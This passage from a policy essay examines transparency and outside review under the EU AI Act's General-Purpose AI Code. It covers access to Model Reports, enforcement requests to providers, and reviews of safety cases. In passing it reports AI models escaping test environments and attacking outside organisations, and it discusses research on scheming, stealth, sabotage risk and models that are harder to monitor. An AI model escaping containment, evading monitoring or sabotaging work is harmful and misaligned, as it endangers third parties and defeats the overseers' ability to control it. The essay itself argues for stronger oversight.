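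Her main argument is harder to apply to the AI Act. The DSA requires platforms to publish their risk assessments, while the AI Act doesn't mention Model Reports and the Code asks for published summaries only where "necessary". A company that gives the AI Office a full Model Report can therefore more reasonably expect it to stay confidential. The change from publishing reports to publishing summaries, which providers won during the drafting, may therefore also have weakened the public's case for getting the full reports from the Commission.

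The DSA has a rule on professional secrecy, as the AI Act does in Article 78. Anjinho accepted the DSA's rule but read it as protecting only really sensitive information. Article 78 allows a similar reading, which would support redacting a Model Report but not withholding all of it.

The procedural rules help the Commission more because they give only the provider access to the file. The courts relied partly on similar restrictions when they accepted the presumption for mergers and state aid. If the Commission opened proceedings against a provider, it could argue that the Model Report belonged to a closed file of the same kind. The argument would be weaker for a report that the AI Office had only received and stored. Still, the journalist in the X case told the Ombudsman that the Commission had refused two similar requests without having opened a formal investigation.

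In December 2024 the Commission wrote its approach into its internal rules. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* reports that these rules contain the Commission's first formal list of documents it presumes to be confidential. The list covers procedures under the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Someone who requests such a document has to show, without having seen it, that there is an overriding public interest in its disclosure.

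Privacy International, which campaigns for privacy rights and has had its own requests refused, objects that no court had approved a presumption for either law. It quotes internal guidance under which the Commission refuses access to some files even where the courts have "not (yet)" recognised a presumption. Privacy International doesn't discuss AI Act files, but the Commission might therefore refuse access to those from investigations without a court ruling that allows it to.

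Two lawsuits against the new rules, one by the environmental law group ClientEarth, were before the General Court in November 2025. Anjinho declined to judge the rules while the cases were pending, but noted that the rules can't override Regulation 1049/2001. A judgment against the presumption for DSA files would make it harder for the Commission to extend that presumption to the AI Act.

A narrow request would be more likely to succeed than one for a whole Model Report. Someone could ask for the section that justifies the company's risk limit, or for any existing list of models the AI Office has received reports on. Such a list would reveal little about any company's technology, but it would help outsiders identify models that might be missing a public summary.

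### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has much stronger powers than any outsider. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before that date. The chairs of the safety and security chapter had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100.

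The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that companies with the most advanced models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He contrasts the requests with the "very cooperative" supervision of the previous year. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

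By then, two providers had reported serious failures. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. People outside the companies learned from these disclosures that safeguards around some tests had failed.

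In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. If so, even the regulator could not judge the incidents from what the companies chose to share. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

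Uuk's newsletter, citing the news service Rapporteur, reports that in November the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Code requires companies to cover such developments in their Model Reports, so the AI Office may have found too little detail there, or may have wanted newer information.

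The same month, three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. As Uuk summarises it, they wrote that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, for instance about their test results and computing power.

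The term "self-declarations" fits the way companies set and apply their own risk limits under the Code. Computing power matters because a company that understated it might avoid the duties on systemic risk altogether. But the term is too simple for the whole system, because the Code also requires outside evaluation of some models and the Commission can now test a model itself. The Commission may lack enough people to do so often.

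The signatories also wanted the Commission to follow up its questions with stronger measures, up to fines and removing a model from the market. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations of the two companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

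Any case would face a legal difficulty, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers had already disputed the Act's reach in October. The Commission could point to Article 55, which covers systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. If the companies won on this point, the AI Office would have less power over the testing stage, where outsiders can see least.

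An investigation could also make it harder for the public to get the companies' Model Reports. The Commission could treat them as part of a confidential case file, as it did with X's risk assessment.

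## Whether a say in the rules can replace scrutiny of each model

If Model Reports stay confidential, the drafting of the Code was the public's main chance to influence how companies handle systemic risk. That may be enough if the decisions that matter are in the rules, but it is not enough if companies make them later, when they apply the rules to a model.

### What participation in rule-making is for

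Political theorists give two kinds of reason to accept a rule as legitimate: people had a fair chance to influence it (input legitimacy), or it works well (output legitimacy). Unver (2026), in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, finds that the AI Act does more for output legitimacy than for input legitimacy. Experts, regulators and standards bodies settle questions such as how much risk is acceptable. Unver considers these political questions, on which expertise "cannot replace public reasoning".

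Unver writes about harmonised standards, voluntary codes of conduct for lower-risk products and supervised test programmes, not about the General-Purpose AI Code. Part of the criticism doesn't apply to that Code, because the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act, while a company that ignores a voluntary code of conduct risks little more than its reputation. But Unver also objects that voluntary codes move judgements about acceptable risk into "internal corporate processes", and the General-Purpose AI Code does this by letting each company set its own limit.

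*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the Act's democratic basis as the strongest among the governance regimes it examines, because the European Parliament passed the Act after wide consultation. It still calls the Act's legitimacy "strained", partly because standards bodies decide what a word like "fairness" requires in practice. The Code has a similar weakness, because Parliament passed the duty to reduce systemic risk but thirteen unelected people wrote the details.

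The public's role was also temporary. *Exploring Democratic AI Governance* (2025) finds that AI legislation in the EU, Brazil and Canada lacks "institutionalised avenues" for citizens to stay involved. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a small survey of experts, ten respondents (45%) put the lack of ways for civil society and citizens to take part among the three most important gaps in EU AI regulation.

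Better participation would not remove the need for checks, since a company can break a rule that everyone helped to write. Unver recommends giving civil society a part in writing voluntary codes and linking those codes to independent audits.

### Arguments that the rules are enough

No prominent author seems to have argued that drafting the Code made outside scrutiny of models unnecessary. The argument below is a reconstruction, though some of its premises come from people who would reject the conclusion.

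The argument that a say in the rules can replace scrutiny of each model starts from a division of labour, in which the public settles questions of value and experts apply the answers. People can have a view on whether companies should check their models for discrimination without understanding machine learning. Hacker and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe the trade-off that the drafters faced. Harm to fundamental rights may be more likely now than the most extreme dangers, but covering it makes companies' costs harder to predict. On this argument, once the rules settle that choice, experts can apply them to each model without the public's involvement, much as citizens can debate a speed limit without checking the readings from every speed camera.

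The comparison fails where the rules set no limit. Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the company had not defined severe harm there, and had written elsewhere that the question was "the purview of society". Society had not answered it, so a handful of reviewers had to settle a question that, on this argument, belongs to the public. They defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

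Evidence about a model is also technical, and some of it is dangerous to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that many important details are "legitimately confidential" and need experts to interpret them, but it concludes that independent experts should see those details, not only the regulator.

People can also spot some weaknesses in a technical argument without secret information. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and that an AI system would therefore need exceptional stealth to cause it. Barrett and colleagues responded with the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any need for stealth.

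Speed is a harder problem. METR worked from 6 March to 27 April 2026 on a review of one section of an Anthropic Risk Report (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Barrett and colleagues put about four person-months into the DeepMind safety case. Six people working full time might have finished that work in about three weeks, but a company that releases several models a year would resist even that delay.

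Scrutiny doesn't have to come before release, however. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't tie its regular Risk Reports to releases, although a significantly more capable model gets its own analysis. Outside reviewers could follow a similar schedule, based on the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for a company's most capable models. But if review comes after release, people may use a dangerous model for weeks before anyone discovers the danger.

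Rapid progress can also be a reason to disclose more. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that companies should disclose breakthrough capabilities when they discover them, so the public has more time to prepare.

One could also argue that the rules are enough because the AI Office receives the full Model Report and can demand more information. The Office can also order changes to correct a fault, which no outside commenter can do, but only if it notices the fault. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Act gives citizens no right to sue under it and that, with so little public information about models, supervision falls almost entirely on the authorities.

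A comment period for every model might also favour the organisations with the most staff. Written feedback fell from round to round even while the Code was being drafted, when participants had only one text to read. Unver sees the same problem in standards bodies, where taking part requires expertise and money and therefore favours industry. A campaign group with two employees could not study every release, but a rival AI company could, and it might use its comments to slow a competitor down.

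That imbalance matters less when people check facts than when they write rules. Drafters weighing competing wishes may give forty letters more weight than one, but a miscounted test result is wrong even if only one student points it out.

### Arguments that each model needs outside scrutiny

Participants in the drafting had no say in how much risk a particular company would accept, because the Code leaves that to the company. Martino Lena objects to letting companies decide this. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly points out that the Code lets companies choose the safeguards they consider "appropriate" and then justify the choice. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) adds that the Code gives companies too little guidance on turning the required risk tiers into a working system.

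Someone who agrees that companies may set their own limits has not agreed to every limit a company might choose a year later, such as the 50% on hacking tasks in the invented example. Participants arguably did have a say in the decision to delegate, because the drafts were public and anyone in the working groups could have asked for a common limit. The chairs also had a reason not to set one, since they wanted rules that would outlast the current technology.

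A consultation on rules also cannot catch a false statement about a model. This argument is a reconstruction too, but METR's review of the Anthropic report gives a real case. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold.

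Five employees had at first answered differently, and Anthropic had followed up with them. It told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Even a real "no" meant little, because the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%". An employee who saw a 40% chance would have had to choose the same answer as one who saw no chance.

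Despite the mistake, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this, and relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's record in public use.

Better rules could make such mistakes rarer, for instance by requiring companies to report missing answers. The AI Office could also find the mistakes, since it can demand the same information that METR received. But the participants in the drafting could have written a perfect rule about surveys and still not known that this company had miscounted, because finding the error requires someone to compare the company's claim with the answers.

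The participants also could not examine models that did not exist yet. Written comments closed in March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and before AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, became much more common. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Code names loss of control as a systemic risk but offers little guidance on how to control an agent, for example with an emergency stop.

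Agents can also behave differently in different places. When Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its own offices, an improved version did much better than the first. At the offices of the Wall Street Journal, the same improved system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The results from Anthropic's offices alone would have given the wrong idea of how it would do elsewhere.

Good rules depend on evidence about individual models. Rules are supposed to cover cases that nobody has seen, and the duty to assess the risk of cyberattacks applies to a model from 2026 as much as to one from 2024. The Code can also change as agents develop, but whoever revises it will need to know how recent models failed.

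A small regulator also gains from outside checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues against relying entirely on governments for the necessary expertise, capacity and speed. Its listed authors include Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, four of the thirteen people who led the drafting of the Code. Not every listed author endorses every claim in the paper, but these four evidently still considered audits relevant after writing the shared rules.

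Outside comments take time to read, and weak ones could overwhelm an evaluation unit of 36 people. This is a good reason to limit who comments, or on what, but not to exclude outsiders entirely, because a careful review can save officials work. METR employs about 30 people, and its risk evaluations deal almost entirely with AI agents.

### Which questions the rules can settle

People can answer some questions about a model's release in advance for every company, but they can answer others only by looking at the model and the evidence.

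| Question | Can shared rules settle it? | What the Code does |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks must a company assess? | Yes | Names four and requires a search for others |
| Must outsiders test the model? | Yes | Requires it, with two exceptions |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Partly | Leaves the limit to the company |
| Should the worst result count for more than the average? | Partly | Leaves the method to the company, which must justify it |
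| Was this test hard enough? | No | Gives the AI Office the evidence; requires outside testing of some models |
| Does this safeguard work? | No | The same |
| Did the company report its results correctly? | No | Gives the AI Office the results and some samples |

A consultation is a good way to decide which risks to include. Disputes about whether to include discrimination are mostly about what matters or what the law means, so more test results would not settle them. If the drafting was fair, a company can reasonably tell a critic that the public has had its say on that subject. Providers had better access to the drafting, which makes this answer less convincing, but the remedy would be a fairer consultation rather than a debate about discrimination every time a company releases a model.

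A rule can require state-of-the-art tests, but someone still has to examine each test to check whether it is sound. Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show exceptional stealth on the company's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached this conclusion by studying the tasks, which no one could have done in a consultation on the rules.

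Other questions mix values and evidence. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) used 19 public benchmarks to score 18 models on the four risks that the Code names. The scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they were based on the worst results instead of the average. How cautious to be is partly a question of values, and a shared rule could specify which figure every company should report. Evidence is still needed to determine whether the benchmarks measure real danger.

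Their public dashboard also shows that outsiders can do some checking without a Model Report, but they can't use the dashboard to check tests that a company designed and ran itself.

Setting the limit on acceptable risk also takes both a value judgment and technical evidence. A shared rule could state how many deaths or how much damage would be unacceptable, and the public could debate those figures. Turning them into a maximum score on a hacking test would require evidence about what a model with that score can do, and the right score might change as attackers get better tools. The Code currently leaves both the figures and the score to the company.

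### Comments on Frameworks only

Companies could publish their full Frameworks for comment while keeping their Model Reports confidential. The public would then see each company's limits, which the drafting of the Code left open, without having to read a new report at every release.

Outsiders already assess the published versions. Using only Anthropic's public policy, Stelling and colleagues gave the company 25% on whether its board has a committee that oversees decisions about risk, because the board plays a role but has no such committee.

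Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, such as what a company means by "safe" and when it stops testing. Companies would still make these choices themselves but would have to disclose them. Readers could compare two companies' choices much more easily if both companies described them under the same headings.

These policies change often. Anthropic changed the text of its Responsible Scaling Policy twice in April 2026 alone. A comment period for every edit would waste people's time, so it would make more sense to hold one only when a company raises a risk limit or drops a safeguard.

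Companies might also consult people without giving them any influence. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and ten interviews. According to the guidance, involving outsiders should shift power towards affected people and allow public scrutiny. In practice, companies involved them mainly for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers. The AI Office would therefore do better to run the consultation itself, or at least to require companies to answer in writing.

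Comments on Frameworks would help most with the limits on acceptable risk. They would not have revealed the missing answer in Anthropic's survey.

### Redacted reports with a duty to respond

A company could instead publish most of each Model Report and be required to answer serious criticism. Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar system in *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*. Under a public redaction policy, the company would redact little beyond intellectual property and dangerous information, and it would flag any redaction that hid something important about the level of risk. Outside groups with no conflict of interest would check the redactions and comment on the report. The company could respond before publication, though Greenblatt doesn't say it would have to.

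METR has already tried part of this. It read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work on its own initiative, including five passages withheld from the public. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) considers what kind of information each redaction covered and whether the stated reason was right. It also considers whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

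METR concluded that publishing the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and little benefit for the public. It thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. It also said that a passage withheld to protect intellectual property contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Readers thus learned something about the withheld text from a group that had read it. But Anthropic wrote this report with publication in mind, and a company might need to remove more from a Model Report written for a regulator.

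Greenblatt has another worry, which applies even to published Model Reports. Employees who have to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. He would rather have companies collect the evidence on both sides. He also gives the main counterargument, that developers should carry the burden of proof and should not go ahead if they cannot make a good case. The Code puts the burden on companies, so its Model Reports need critical readers all the more. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that DeepMind's system was unsafe, to counter the bias of a company assessing its own work.

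A duty to respond could get mistakes corrected. After reviewing the employee survey, METR expected Anthropic to make clear in the public report that one employee never gave a direct answer. But METR knew this only because Anthropic had privately described the follow-up. Members of the public could read in the model's system card that five employees, including this one, had first answered differently, but they could not have known about the missing answer.

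Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that public criticism might discourage companies from publishing safety cases. A legal duty to publish would prevent them from stopping. The Commission found no legal basis in the Act for the drafts' broader publication provisions, so lawmakers would probably have to create one.

### Vetted outside reviewers

Reviewers with confidential access can check material that is redacted from public reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that these reviewers publish a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases the regulator receive the full version. The Code, by contrast, requires outside evaluators only to test the model, not to review the company's whole argument. No test of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, would have revealed a mistake in a staff survey.

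The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but such audits are not yet feasible. For now, a vetted reviewer can find many honest mistakes but might miss a deliberate lie.

The reviewers' independence depends on their contracts. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of its research-automation claims, but it did not use that right and made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not requested one for the August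 2026 report.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists several ways to make reviewers more independent, including public or pooled funding, a list of auditors whom the regulator assigns in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Rotation would stop a company from choosing a friendly reviewer each time. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. These officials would not depend on the companies for pay, but they would strengthen the regulator's own checks without adding reviewers independent of the regulator.

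It is also unclear whether there are enough reviewers. In October 2024, as drafting of the Code began, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) listed the capacity to review safety cases as a challenge for both developers and regulators. If each review takes four person-months, a full-time team of six could complete about 18 a year. That might be enough for the most capable models from the 5 to 15 companies that the chairs expected the safety chapter to cover. But DeepMind's safety case covered one kind of risk, and a Model Report has to cover at least four, so reviewing it could take longer.

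Vetted reviewers are experts, so Unver's objection to rule by experts applies to them too. They can judge whether a test was sound, but they have no better claim than anyone else to decide how much danger the public should accept. Greenblatt suggests admitting several groups with different perspectives. A group might qualify by collecting signatures, paying a large deposit or being appointed by a government. Its members might also have to promise not to take money from any AI company for five years. Signatures would let in a popular campaign with little money, but a large deposit would again favour the groups with the most resources.
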